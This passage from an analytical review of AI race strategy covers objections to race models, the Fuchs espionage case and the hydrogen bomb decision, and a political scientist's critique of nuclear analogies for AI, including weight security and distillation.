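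One reader of the report objected that such models leave out too much. A government that feared losing the race could start a war, attack its rival's data centres or have the competing company shut down, and a model that omits even one important move may give the wrong answer. The author replied that by this standard nobody could predict anything. The objection is still strong against precise results, because serious proposals for AI strategy already include sabotage and military attack.

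The reader also pointed out that a leader can relax only if it knows it is ahead, and it may not know this if everyone keeps their work secret. The author answered that projects can hide their methods while the world can see roughly what they have achieved. Later developments support the author, because public tests now show the lag between leading models to within a few months, though they do not cover unreleased models.

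The third objection was that even allies spy on each other, so one more theft would add little hostility to a race with such high stakes. The author accepted that governments expect some spying, but thought that finding an unsuspected spy in a sensitive post was different. The atomic case supports the author's view. Four days after Fuchs confessed, Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue. Six weeks later he ordered an all-out programme, which pursued a design that did not work. Hirsch and Mathews write that the revelations about Fuchs definitely influenced this second order.

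Narrowing the gap could make a race safer in some conditions. The 2021 report described a then unpublished model by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe in which a follower far behind a hated rival may take extreme risks because it has no other chance of winning. A theft that brought it closer would give it less reason to take those risks. The report's author thought the added hostility would usually outweigh this effect. Hatz, who reviewed the 2022 version, reports that it emphasises the dangers of closely matched competitors.

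Preventing theft has drawbacks. According to the report, secrecy makes AI systems harder for outsiders to study, so dangerous flaws may go unnoticed. Strict background checks could also slow the more careful companies while less careful competitors hire the people those companies reject.

### Criticism of nuclear analogies

Many critics think comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons are misleading. Hatz, a political scientist at Uppsala University, collected the main objections in a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. AI is a general-purpose technology used throughout the economy, while nuclear weapons are a narrow class of arms. Software is hard to detect and changes quickly and unpredictably, and private companies lead its development. People also disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas Hiroshima left little doubt about the bomb.

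Several of these differences affect espionage. Because AI has so many uses, its developers sell access to millions of customers, and a rival can distil a model through an ordinary account. The Manhattan Project offered outsiders no comparable access. Private companies also hold the weights, so how well the weights are protected depends partly on how much those companies are willing to spend on security.

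Hatz thinks the comparison is useful anyway. Nuclear history gives researchers concepts for thinking about rivalry and examples of failed policies to avoid, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. The two technologies do not have to be very similar for this to help, and finding out that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also useful.

Her defence is reasonable, but her sample favours it. She included only works that used nuclear history to draw lessons for AI, so everyone in her sample already thought the comparison was worthwhile. Her argument also does not cover estimates that borrow numbers from the atomic case, such as Dean's rate of spies and Ord's guess about how fast secrets would leak, because these depend on the two situations being alike. Ord warned that future technologies might involve companies and open academic work instead of rival wartime programmes, and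 he compared the history of the bomb to a traveller's account of a nearby country.

Hatz also suggests that the most relevant nuclear precedent may change faster than researchers can study it. The 2021 report, for example, was mainly about the theft of ideas and know-how, but three years later RAND published a whole study on protecting model weights.
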